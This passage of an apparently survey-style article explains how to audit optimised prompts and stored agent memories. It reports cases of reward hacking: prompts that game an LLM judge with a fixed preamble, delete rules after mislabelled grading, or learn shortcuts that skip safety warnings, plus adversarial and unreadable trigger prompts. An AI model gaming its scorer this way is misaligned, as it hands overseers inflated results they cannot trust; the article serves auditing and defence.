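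An optimiser can also miss an exploit that reinforcement learning would find. In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap by showing GEPA sample answers from a "teacher", a model already trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. The answers helped even without the teacher's reasoning, so researchers might be able to study a trained model whose reasoning is missing or unreadable by having GEPA write a prompt that imitates it. The prompt would be a guess at what the model learned, because two models can give similar answers for different reasons.

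*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with an evolutionary prompt search on a different problem, finding loopholes in regulations. On a historical dataset, reinforcement learning found 61% of the loopholes and the prompt search found 53%. Both found 52% on a synthetic dataset, while on a fictional one the prompt search found 59% and reinforcement learning found 52%. Neither method found every loophole, so an optimised prompt that shows no loopholes is weak evidence that the score has none.

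### Predicting a failure from the text

The sycophancy prompt describes something obviously wrong, but a rule can also be true of every training example and fail later. Malenfant (2026) gives a clear case in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Malenfant printed the prompts GEPA learned, then changed the task to see what would happen.

The task is a game for two agents. Each chooses among four options whose values are visible, but one option is secretly unsafe, and the agent should pick the safe option with the highest value. Only the agent's partner can look up which option is unsafe and then post a warning. A partner that does the lookup loses 0.10 and gives up an easy question worth 0.35. A correct final choice is worth 0.15, and both agents get another 0.50 if both choose correctly. In the training games, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, a pattern the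 game's instructions didn't mention.

Optimisation raised the team success rate of the model Muse Spark 1.1 from 22.2% to 100% of games, and cut the rate at which its agents paid for information from 51.1% to 0.3% of occasions. The reason is in the printed prompt, where the "critical domain facts" put the probability that the highest-valued option is unsafe at about 1. The agent should therefore answer the easy question, skip the top option and take the next one. Each agent earns 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00 if both do this, compared with 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55 if both pay for information and use it.

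Anyone who reads this rule can work out when it will fail. Malenfant kept the prompts fixed and removed the correlation between value and safety, and team success fell to 12.5%. When the unsafe option always had the lowest value, success fell to zero. Without the optimised prompts, the same model succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of these altered games respectively, so the games weren't hard in themselves. Whether the rule counts as reward hacking is debatable, since it was correct throughout training and nobody had forbidden it. But a developer who wanted agents that warn each other would have ended up with agents that got a perfect score without doing so.

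Separate runs of the optimiser can also produce different rules. Three runs with Claude Opus 4.8 all produced teams that succeeded every time. One team always paid for information and kept succeeding in the altered games. The other two almost never paid, and their performance in those games collapsed, as Muse's had.

The printed Opus prompt comes from one of the runs that collapsed. It includes advice to pay for information when the team's reward is at stake, because 0.10 is small compared with 0.50, yet the agents in that run paid on 0.0% of occasions. The agent has separate prompts for its first move, its warning and its final choice. The advice probably failed because it is in the prompt for the final choice, which the model receives after it has decided whether to pay. The prompt for the first move is still a generic one-line instruction. Someone who read the three prompts as a single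 document would wrongly expect the agents to pay.

Malenfant also changed the training games so that the same visible values appeared with different unsafe options, so agents could no longer win every game by following a rule about those values. Malenfant gave credit for information only when it improved the result. With prompts learned this way, Muse's agents always bought the information, and the team succeeded in all three versions. But the agents also bought it when they didn't need it. When the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one, only 7.3% of their purchases led to a better result than the best alternative without a purchase.

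### Changes that look like style

Some exploits are readable but look innocent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt optimisers commercially, mostly for contract review. One agent had to find clauses that broke a client's rules and explain the problem. A language model acting as judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge tended to reward. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

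The test suites that scored explanations had fewer than 20 cases each, and Wahi ran them once, so the percentages are rough, but the jump is hard to attribute to chance. A reviewer could easily have approved the change, because many organisations want reports in standard language. The clue was that explanation scores had improved enormously and detection scores hadn't.

A deletion is even easier to miss. In another of Wahi's cases, a software bug had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. When the agent correctly reported that tax clauses were missing, the judge marked it wrong, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the prompt. Everything left in the prompt was fine, so only a comparison with the previous version would have revealed the damage. In a cruder case, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The harness could not parse the judge's replies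 and gave every item 3 out of 5, which happened to be closer to the human average, so the empty prompt scored best. Wahi's team caught this by reading the prompt.

The order in which a prompt asks for output can matter more than the content of its instructions, yet many readers would skip over it as formatting. Wahi spent four rounds rewriting the scoring guide for a judge of code quality, with no lasting gain in the judge's agreement with reference scores. Wahi then changed the output format so that the judge had to give its reasons before its score, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is only five more matches among 54 code repositories, and a model had produced most of the reference scores, so the result needs repeating.

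### What a small edit can do

In a second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi compares prompt optimisation with training the weights and with best-of-n selection, which samples several answers to each question and returns the highest-scoring one.

| What changes | What persists | What people can inspect | Usual limit on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new version of the model | Numbers that are hard to interpret | Training data, computing power, a penalty for drifting from the original model |
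| Selection | The scorer and the selection procedure | The candidate answers and the choice among them | Number of samples |
| Text | A prompt, set of examples or memory | Every line added, removed or revised | Number of runs, edits or examples |

Training, selection and prompt optimisation can all exploit the same flaw in a scorer. If the scorer gives longer answers higher scores, training can make the model wordier, selection can keep the wordiest answer, and prompt optimisation can add an instruction to elaborate. Limiting the size of a prompt edit does not guarantee that its effect will be small.

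Wahi makes this precise. Let J(π) be the average true quality of the answers under policy π, and Ĵ(π) their average score. The gap g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π) measures how much the score flatters the agent. Let d be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy's answers have moved from those of the original policy π₀. If the scorer's error on any single answer lies within a range of width M, then

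|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M √(d/2)

A small d therefore limits how much more flattery the optimiser can gain. Training can penalise d directly, and selecting from n samples keeps d below ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for eight samples. The number of words or lines changed in a prompt gives no comparable limit, because one line can change almost every answer and a long addition may change none.

A small d also doesn't protect against a scorer's mistake about something the model already does often. Wahi illustrates this with an artificial model that has five possible answers. Half the time it gives an answer that is worthless but that the scorer rates 0.9 out of 1. A limited adjustment, standing in for a prompt edit, makes that answer even more common. The average score rises from 0.75 to 0.87, while true quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04. Because the numbers are invented, the example shows that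 such a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

### Readable and unreadable prompts that mislead

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find a prompt that made GPT-5 Mini worse at mathematics while still stating the task correctly and completely. The resulting prompt is an ordinary instruction mixed with statements that honey never spoils, the Nile is more than 6,650 kilometres long, and dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy on 30 competition problems fell from 76% to 10%. In most of its answers, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of giving a number. Every sentence in the prompt is clear, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this effect by reading it.

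Other methods produce text with no clear meaning. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) lists AutoPrompt, an early optimiser that used gradients to search for trigger tokens (words or parts of words). A gradient estimates how the score would change if one token replaced another, and computing it requires access to the model's weights. The search tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. This procedure doesn't favour sentences that make sense, and later versions such as GCG can produce strings that look random. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and they don't expect one unless somebody trains the prompt-writing model to write illegibly.

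A learned continuous prompt, or soft prompt, has no words in it. A model normally converts each token w into a vector E(w), a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, before processing it. A developer with access to the model can skip the tokens and use training to adjust a few vectors v₁, …, v_k directly. To make the result look readable, one can replace each vector with its nearest token:

w_j = arg min_w ‖v_j − E(w)‖

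But the model processes v_j, not E(w_j). A vocabulary of around a hundred thousand tokens is very sparse in a space with thousands of dimensions, so very different vectors can share the same nearest token. Two soft prompts can translate into identical words but have different effects, and the words can describe a task unrelated to the one the prompt makes the model perform. For an auditor, a soft prompt is numerical material to test rather than read, like search indexes and weights. Some optimisers, such as INSTINCT, use soft prompts only to guide the search for an ordinary instruction, which a person can read.

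### A reading checklist

For a prompt written in ordinary language, an auditor can work through the following points:

- **Compare it with the starting prompt.** Look at the deletions as carefully as the additions, and check the labels on the examples that led to each deletion.
- **Find out which step receives each part.** Advice about a decision is useless if the model sees it only after making that decision.
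- **Look for conditions that shouldn't affect the answer.** These include how trusting the user is, who is grading, and whether the question contains a hint.
- **Search for mentions of rewards, scores, graders and experts.** They may be harmless, but they often sit close to an exploit.
- **List every regularity that the prompt treats as a fact.** For each one, build a test case in which it is false.
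- **Treat examples, jargon and fixed phrases as instructions.** If they appeared alongside an exploit, remove them with it.
- **Check for names, numbers and answers from the training tasks.** They can raise the score without helping on new tasks.
- **Break the score into its parts.** Be suspicious if explanations or formatting improve while accuracy stays the same.
- **Test the agent with the starting prompt as well.** It may already have been hacking, in which case the optimiser had no reason to write the exploit down.
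- **Run the optimiser several times.** If the runs produce different rules, test each rule separately, even if the scores are identical.
- **Delete whatever seems irrelevant and run the agent again.** Trivia can do damage, and so can the order of the output fields.

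## Checking stored lessons against the episodes behind them

A reader can often spot a bad instruction in a prompt, but a bad lesson is harder to spot because a lesson is a claim about something that happened, and a false claim can be as clear and sensible as a true one. Suppose the coding agent's store contains the line "Never upgrade numerical packages, because new versions break charts." A reviewer who didn't know the project might well approve it, but the terminal log shows only that version 2 of one package broke the charts drawn by one library.

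### Tracing a lesson to its sources

The auditor starts from the lesson's lineage record and opens the episodes it lists. If the lesson came from an older lesson, the auditor follows the chain back to an episode. The auditor then splits the lesson into separate claims and looks for each one in the log.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, turn this into a formal test. They break a memory m into a set of "obligations" O(m), which are the facts, relations and qualifications that must all hold for the memory to be true. Given evidence E, the verdict is

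Y(m, E) = 1 if E supports every obligation in O(m), and 0 otherwise

For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence of the move, of the job, and that the job caused the move. The coding agent's lesson fails the test:

| Claim in the lesson | Evidence in the terminal log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A new version broke the charts | They failed under version 2 and rendered again under version 1 | Supported |
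| New versions break charts in general | The agent tried only version 2 | Unsupported |
| The problem affects numerical packages in general | The log covers one package | Unsupported |
| The agent should never upgrade | The charting library did not support version 2 at the time, but could do so later | Unsupported |

Liu and Zhao applied the test to 400 memories that models had written from long conversations. In one conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and had supportive friends. In the stored memory, she was actively building the academy with their support. Each part had some basis in the conversation, but the model had turned her hope into work already under way and her friends' general support into support for the academy.

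The passages that the writing model cited were not enough to support 42.5% of the memories in one dataset and 51.0% in the other. When Liu and Zhao added up to 12 other passages from before the memory was written, they found support for about 60% of these memories, which left 17–21% of all the memories unsupported. An auditor who finds no support in the linked episode should therefore search the rest of the history before rejecting the lesson. These were memories of conversations, so the rates may differ for lessons about tasks.

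Leaving all the checking to another model is risky. The checkers in this study accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories, depending on the model and the method. Asking for more detailed checks could also lead a checker to reject valid memories. When one checker, Gemma, had to confirm four more details, all of them true, the share of valid memories it accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

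Sometimes the episode behind a lesson directly contradicts it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that learned the rule that a task with a lamp is finished once the object is next to the lit lamp. The episode behind the rule showed otherwise, and an agent that followed the rule failed a task it could solve without memory.

Stored lessons can be checked this way only if the record of which episodes they came from survives when lessons are merged. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of IBM's consolidation step rebuilt each merged lesson's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else. IBM's developers now record how many original lessons went into each merged lesson and check that these counts add up to the number of originals. In one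 run, 290 lessons became 191, of which 144 had a count of one. If the counts had added up to 280, ten lessons would have disappeared without a record.

### Repeated consolidation of good evidence

A lesson can go wrong even if every episode behind it is sound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this on household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and everyday tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld). They also built ARC-AGI Stream, a set of puzzles in which a model must write a program that turns one coloured grid into another. Each puzzle combines one of six rules for selecting shapes, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with one of seven changes, such as recolouring or mirroring them. Because the researchers know which rule each puzzle uses, they can see when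 a model merges lessons from unrelated puzzles.

The study compared two schedules for writing lessons. In one-pass consolidation, a model reads all the episodes together and writes the lessons. In streamed consolidation, it reads a few episodes at a time, along with the lessons so far, and updates the lessons after each batch. An agent that learns while it works usually does something like streamed consolidation.

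GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of the puzzles without any memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those same 19 puzzles and try them again. After one-pass consolidation it solved 18. Under streamed consolidation, its accuracy had fallen to 52.6%, or 10 of the 19, by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles the model failed, but in the body 54% is its accuracy.)

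The researchers picked these puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, so it might have failed a few on a second try even without memory. A larger, more informative test covered 33 puzzles that the model solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles, and 38.5% after ten. The model solved every puzzle at least once in ten attempts without memory, but never solved 13 of them after ten rounds of consolidation. The selection of puzzles can't explain the drop from 55.1% to 38.5%, because the model had lessons in both cases.

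The other tasks showed a similar pattern. In ScienceWorld, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes below the score without memory. In WebShop, success with Agent Workflow Memory fell from 0.64 when the lessons came from 8 examples to 0.20 when they came from 128, which was no better than with no memory.

Zhang and colleagues also let four stronger models manage their own memory inside a coding agent, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete what they had stored. These are the percentages of 50 test puzzles that each model solved:

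| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps | Change from peak, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 | −12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 | −10 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 | −22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 | −22 |

Picking the best score afterwards somewhat exaggerates the decline, and each puzzle is worth two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 also finished above its starting score. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro would have scored higher at the end with an empty memory.

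Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens with unrelated puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points, so long inputs did not explain the problem. A better prompt solved it only partly. GEPA, the prompt optimiser described earlier, raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt it found included an instruction to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

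### The controls that kept the episodes

To find out which part of consolidation did the damage, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what it could do to its memory after each one. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of the test puzzles. These are the results after 400 steps:

| What the model could do | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
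| Add lessons, with the existing ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
| Add lessons, with the existing ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the solved puzzles and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Rewriting lessons seems to cause much of the harm, and deleting them helps. Hiding the existing lessons from the model also helped here, probably because it couldn't build on its earlier mistakes. But hiding them did not help reliably when the model updated after every eight puzzles, and it let duplicates pile up until they no longer fitted in the model's input.

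Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap, from 70.0% to 76.6%, to information lost when the model first turns a puzzle into a lesson. A simpler explanation may be the storage format. The 76.6% is for solutions stored as program code, whereas the lessons were in ordinary language. Solutions stored in ordinary language gave 70.4% accuracy, almost the same as the best result with lessons.

In another control, the agent could choose whether to keep an episode, delete it or turn it into a lesson. It kept many episodes and wrote few lessons. Over 400 steps, agents with this choice generally solved more puzzles than agents that had to consolidate every time, but the advantage was not consistent in ten repeated runs. When memory was updated after every puzzle, the agents with a choice scored 49.0% and the others 43.2%. When it was updated after every eight puzzles, they scored 39.8% and the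 others 47.8%. The benefit of the episodes was clearer. A model given only the episodes got nearly all the gain, while one given only the lessons did no better than a model without memory.

### Wrong grouping

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways consolidation distorts lessons. In the first, the model combines episodes that don't belong together. Models that had to write lessons after every eight puzzles regularly merged puzzles with different selection rules. A model that could wait managed to keep examples of all six rules apart, but only after 568 puzzles.

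In an extreme case, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles ten times and ended up with a single lesson, which was to find the frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the shapes inside. It then tried a new puzzle that only required erasing every shape of one colour. Its program was right on all ten test grids without memory but on none with the lesson, because it treated the shape it should have erased as a frame.

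Suppose the coding agent fails a second time, when a map doesn't render because an access key has expired. A model consolidates the two episodes into one lesson, "If a chart or map does not render, go back to the previous version of the package." This advice works for the first failure but not the second. To catch this, the auditor can write down the cause of each failure from its log before reading the lesson. If the causes differ, the lesson should probably be split in two.

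### Lost conditions

A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it holds. Zhang and colleagues traced one puzzle lesson through a series of rewrites. It began as advice to keep the shapes inside a frame and, if the examples called for it, to mirror each one, with a formula for doing so. A later version left out the mirroring and added a recolouring step. In the final version the recolouring was gone too, and the advice was to shift the shapes if the shapes shifted in the examples. Each version is well written, but a reader of the last one could not tell that mirroring had been an option.

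Our agent's lesson could lose its conditions in the same way:

1. "While this project's charting library lacks support for version 2 of the numerical package, install version 1."
2. "Install version 1 of the numerical package when working on charts."
3. "Prefer older versions of numerical packages."

The second version of the lesson will go wrong when the library changes or the agent moves to another project. The third could stop the agent from installing a security fix. The auditor should compare each version with the one before it, list every "if", "while", "only" and "unless" that has disappeared, and then look for an episode in which the missing condition was false. A successful job with version 2 of the library in another project would refute the third version of the lesson. Some developers build a similar check into the writing step. For example, *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026)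 uses a scoring method that favours lessons that state their conditions and exceptions.

Leaving conditions out of a stored workflow can make an agent perform worse. In one WebShop workflow, the agent was to keep turning to the next page of results until it found a suitable product, with no definition of "suitable" and no limit on the number of pages. When this workflow was removed from the full set of eight, the number of correct purchases out of 50 rose from 7 to 14 for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 18 to 23 for GPT-5 Mini. These were single runs, but both models also turned pages less than half as often without the workflow.

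Many episodes can support a lesson that omits a condition it depends on, because support measures "recurrence, not correctness", as Jayaram and colleagues put it. They found a frequently derived rule for retrieving lists from an app, which was to keep requesting pages until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. That works only if the agent knows the limit. The agent assumed it was 20 when the default was 5, so it mistook the first full page for the last and missed the rest. The developers rewrote the rule by hand to set the limit explicitly and continue until a page came back empty.

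### Overfitting to a narrow stream

A lesson may perfectly fit the episodes it came from and still fail on slightly different tasks. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles of one kind, its lessons kept working on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

Suppose the coding agent draws ten charts for the same sales dashboard. The project's lock file lists the numerical package on line 14 every time, so the agent learns to "install the version on line 14 of the lock file". All ten episodes support the lesson, but it fails as soon as somebody adds a package higher up the list. Ten charts from one project provide hardly more evidence about other projects than one chart does, so the auditor should count how many different situations the episodes cover and check what they have in common that a new task might not share.

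A high vote count doesn't prove that a lesson is sound either. In one household agent, a lesson with 99 votes had started as specific advice on examining an object with a lamp. Later edits turned it into general advice to choose the simplest action, and then into a recommendation to "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which would apply to almost any task. The system kept the votes after each edit, so most of them were for earlier versions of the lesson.

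### Arguments for consolidating anyway

These results don't rule out having models write lessons. With one-pass consolidation, the model still solved 18 puzzles in the test with 19, though it averaged only 70.0% over ten repeated runs, against 55.8% for streaming. There is no matching average without memory for these puzzles, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall the lessons caused. Less frequent updates also helped. On the full puzzle stream, accuracy after 400 steps was 59.0% when the model updated after every 32 puzzles and 43.2% when it updated after each one. A developer could let episodes accumulate and periodically rewrite the lessons from scratch using all of them, but only if the harness has kept the episodes.

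Some curated lessons beat the episodes they came from. This happened twice on AppWorld with ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of short lessons. With Qwen3.5-27B and access to correct solutions, ACE completed 76% of tasks, against 73% for the best set of episodes. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and no correct solutions, it completed 74%, against 70%. These are differences of three and four tasks out of 100, and episodes did better in the other AppWorld comparisons and in all those on ALFWorld and WebShop. The tests also used a model's summary of each episode instead of the complete log, so they mostly compare summaries of single episodes with lessons that combine several.

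IBM's results make a stronger case for careful consolidation. Its system groups similar lessons and merges two only if following one amounts to following the other. With all 191 resulting lessons, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 89.3% of AppWorld tasks, up from 79.8% without memory. An earlier version that condensed everything into 12 rules gained only 2.9 points. Jayaram and colleagues attribute the difference to the 144 lessons that had come up only once, which a summariser tends to discard as unimportant.

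Later evidence can also improve a lesson, if the system revises its stored lessons. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent that searched for an apple and a potato and ran out of steps. After finding such objects in later episodes, the agent revised its memory to attribute the earlier failures to the number of steps that searching took. This example comes from a single run.

The most serious objection to keeping episodes is that they grow without limit, though this is mainly a problem for the model's input. *REM* (2026) reports that one run on a code repository produces tens of thousands of tokens, most of them about approaches that the agent abandoned, and that a full log can crowd out the agent's own reasoning. Jayaram and colleagues found that near-duplicates fill the slots available for retrieval. Zhang and colleagues accept that episodes alone can't be the long-term answer. Disk space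 is less scarce than space in the model's input, so developers can keep the full records in storage and give the agent a short account, as *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) recommends.

### Keeping episodes as evidence

Lee and colleagues built WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the complete, unaltered record. The agent receives all the lessons at the start and is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run.

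Lee and colleagues compared an agent that could open the sources behind its lessons with one given the same lessons and no sources. Access to the sources raised the average score across eight sets of tasks from 87.0 to 90.2. The agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it usually solved without memory, down from 6.5% with the lessons alone. A panel of model judges found that when the agent opened a source in the text-based games, it revised a lesson 24% of the time.

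The researchers also examined 355 cases, across five memory systems, in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times without memory. A model judge attributed 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 cases the item was wrong, and in 41 it was correct but didn't apply to the task. These are the two faults an auditor is most likely to find by going back to the source. In the other 48%, the judge found no link to any stored item.

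A link to the log lets an auditor check a lesson, but the lesson may still be false. Lee and colleagues point out that the summary between the lesson and the log is also a model's interpretation and may be wrong. The auditor should use the summary as a guide to the log, not as evidence.

Overwriting memory can destroy evidence within a few steps. *AMBER* (2026) studied web agents that rewrote their memory at every step. After the environment rejected an action, the error message was still in memory in 25.6% of runs after two steps and 0.8% after five. These agents also repeated rejected actions more often than agents that only added to their memory.

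For each lesson, the harness should therefore keep:

- the complete log of every source episode, including failures, in a place where the consolidating model can't edit it
- every earlier version of the lesson, with the date and the model that wrote it
- the episodes that the model saw when it wrote each version, including any it did not cite
- any later episode that contradicts the lesson

When new evidence overturns a memory, the system in *PACMI* (2026) uses the same links to find every dependent memory and mark it as invalid, but keeps the original text.

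If the episodes have been deleted, the auditor can't check whether a lesson follows from them, but can still test whether it is true today, for example by installing version 2 in a copy of the project and drawing a chart. If the chart renders, the lesson may have been wrong from the start, or right until the charting library changed. If the chart fails, the lesson holds for this project, but the auditor still can't tell whether the agent ever had grounds to apply it elsewhere. The auditor should mark such a lesson as unverified, limit it to the cases the new test covers, and keep the test log as its first source.

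## Testing whether stored lessons change behaviour

A true lesson may have no effect on the agent. The coding agent might install version 1 even without its note, and reading the note can't show whether it would. Asking the agent isn't reliable either, because a model can cite a note that had no influence or follow one without mentioning it.

To find out, an auditor has to change the note, hold everything else fixed, and compare what the agent does.

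### Changing one note

Let x be the task, m the original note, m′ the altered note, and c the rest of the model's input. Let b be a behaviour that the auditor picks in advance, such as installing version 1. The effect of the change is

Δ = P(b | x, c, m′) − P(b | x, c, m)

An agent uses a lesson faithfully if its decisions depend causally on the lesson's content. To test this, an auditor can compare the probability that the agent makes a particular decision when given the original lesson with the probability when the lesson's content is changed. A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the auditor has to estimate both probabilities from repeated runs.

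Every run must start with the same model version, settings and project files. Apart from the lesson being tested, the store must also start the same, or lessons from one run will leak into the next. Rewording a note changes its embedding, so the harness may stop retrieving it. The auditor should insert the altered note by hand where the original appeared in the input, and should also change any copies of the lesson stored elsewhere.

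Deleting the note to test whether it affects the agent's behaviour can give misleading results. In the table below, the lock file always lists version 1, and the first three columns show which version the agent installs.

| Note recommends version 1 | Note recommends version 2 | No note | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | The agent follows the number in the note |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | The note prompts the agent to check the lock file, and the number is irrelevant |
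| 1 | 1 | 1 | The agent checks the lock file anyway |

An auditor who only deleted the note would get the same result in the first two cases.

### The interventions

Zhao and colleagues tested four agent systems in this way, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML):

- ExpeL collects lessons and successful episodes from training tasks and then stops learning. On a new task, the model receives the lessons and the most similar episodes.
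- Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps a short memory of heuristics, partial solutions and code, which it updates after every task. It also retrieves the three most similar past questions with their answers.
- ReasoningBank, which Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBank*, introduced, stores only lessons. The agent judges its own attempts and distils strategies from them.
- G-Memory serves a group of agents. It holds lessons, episodes that people collected beforehand, and episodes from the agents' own work.

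The paper's set-up section lists 13 models. Six are closed (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and seven are open Qwen3 models of different sizes. The abstract also gives the total as 13, but the set-up section gives it as 10. No single system ran on all 13. The nine main benchmarks cover factual questions, mathematics, household tasks and websites.

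The researchers altered episodes in three ways and lessons in four:

| Item | Intervention | What the model receives instead |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Empty | The heading that introduces the examples, with nothing under it |
| Episodes | Shuffle | The same steps in random order |
| Episodes | Irrelevant | Episodes from unrelated tasks |
| Lessons | Empty | The heading, with nothing under it |
| Lessons | Corrupt | The same lessons with random parts damaged |
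| Lessons | Irrelevant | General remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
| Lessons | Filler | Strings of symbols |

They also ran the agents with the section and its heading removed. Comparing this condition with "empty" shows whether the heading alone has an effect.

Some of these interventions are weaker than their names suggest. In the printed example of a corrupted lesson, error markers replace a few words, but the advice to look up a person's exact name is still readable. A model could easily follow that lesson, so a stable score under "corrupt" is weak evidence that the model ignores lessons. An appendix describes a harsher version that reverses causal relations and changes conditions, but the printed example does neither.

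The irrelevant episode has the opposite problem: it could lower the score by misleading the model, because it is also a bad demonstration. It starts with a question about the birthplace of Clara Novello's father, continues with searches for two mathematicians, and ends with the answer "yes". An auditor who changes version 1 to version 2 gives the model a clear lesson with different advice, and none of the printed examples does this.

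### Large effects from episodes, small ones from lessons

Zhao and colleagues tested agents that had both episodes and lessons. Removing the episodes, emptying them or replacing them with irrelevant ones substantially lowered the agents' success rate on most tasks, while most changes to the lessons made almost no difference. They found this with ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet on GPT-4o, and again on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the largest Qwen3 model.

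G-Memory's results on 134 household tasks with the largest Qwen3 model show the contrast clearly. The task counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Alteration | Tasks completed | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 78.4 |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 104 | 77.6 |
| The agents' own episodes emptied | 96 | 71.6 |
| Previously collected episodes replaced with irrelevant ones | 64 | 47.8 |

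The agents may have neglected the lessons because the episodes were more useful to them. ReasoningBank allows a test of this because it has no episodes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four websites in WebArena, a set of browsing tasks, so including a lessons section helped. But damaging the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant remarks or symbols, had a negligible or slightly positive effect. The pattern was much the same with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. For instance, a heading that labels the text as relevant experience might make the model work more carefully.

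Across six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, success rates rose with size, but the agents remained much more sensitive to changes in episodes than to changes in lessons. The larger models should have had better lessons to work from, because in ExpeL the same model writes and uses the lessons.

This doesn't show that agents learn more from the content of episodes than from that of lessons. Episodes also show which commands the environment accepts and what a finished answer looks like, so an agent that loses them may fail because it no longer has a format to copy. The drop after shuffling suggests that the order of steps matters, but a shuffled episode is also a confusing example to copy.

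The pattern was weaker on factual questions. On graduate-level science and engineering questions, agents were about equally sensitive to changes in episodes and in lessons. *ExpeL* had already reported differences between tasks. The success rate was 36% with lessons and 31% with episodes on HotpotQA, 50% and 55% on household tasks, and 37% and 38% on online shopping.

### Vague lessons and misleading ones

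Zhao and colleagues propose three causes: many lessons are too vague to guide a decision, the model gives more weight to nearby text than to stored lessons, and it already knows enough to do some tasks without them. The first cause fits the loss of detail during consolidation.

To study poor lessons, the researchers collected WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three groups. In some, the agent lost track of the task. In others, it followed an old workflow that didn't fit the live page. In the rest, it jumped to conclusions because a lesson suggested that an item should exist or an action should work. The table gives the percentage of failures in each group.

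| Model and site | Distraction from the task | Reliance on a wrong workflow | Premature conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shopping | 45.2 | 32.3 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, shop administration | 40.9 | 27.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, forum | 26.7 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, maps | 18.8 | 31.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, shopping | 79.2 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, shop administration | 75.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
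| Qwen3-32B, forum | 61.9 | 9.5 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, maps | 74.1 | 11.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, shopping | 74.3 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, shop administration | 86.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, forum | 60.9 | 0 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, maps | 72.7 | 9.1 | 18.2 |

Distraction accounts for most of the failures of the two Qwen3 models, while Gemini's are more evenly spread. The groups are probably small, since Gemini's percentages are consistent with as few as 31 cases on the shopping site and 15 on the forum.

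The transcripts show that agents sometimes act on a lesson. In one task, a user asked how much to expect as a refund, including shipping, for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent with lessons recalled a lesson not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. It reported $2,126.32 for an order from October 2022, which a judge marked as incomplete. The agent without lessons opened the details of a different order, reported $365.42, and passed. Another transcript in the same paper dates the $365.42 order to May 2023, so the agent that passed seems to have answered about the wrong year. At least some of the success labels therefore need checking by hand.

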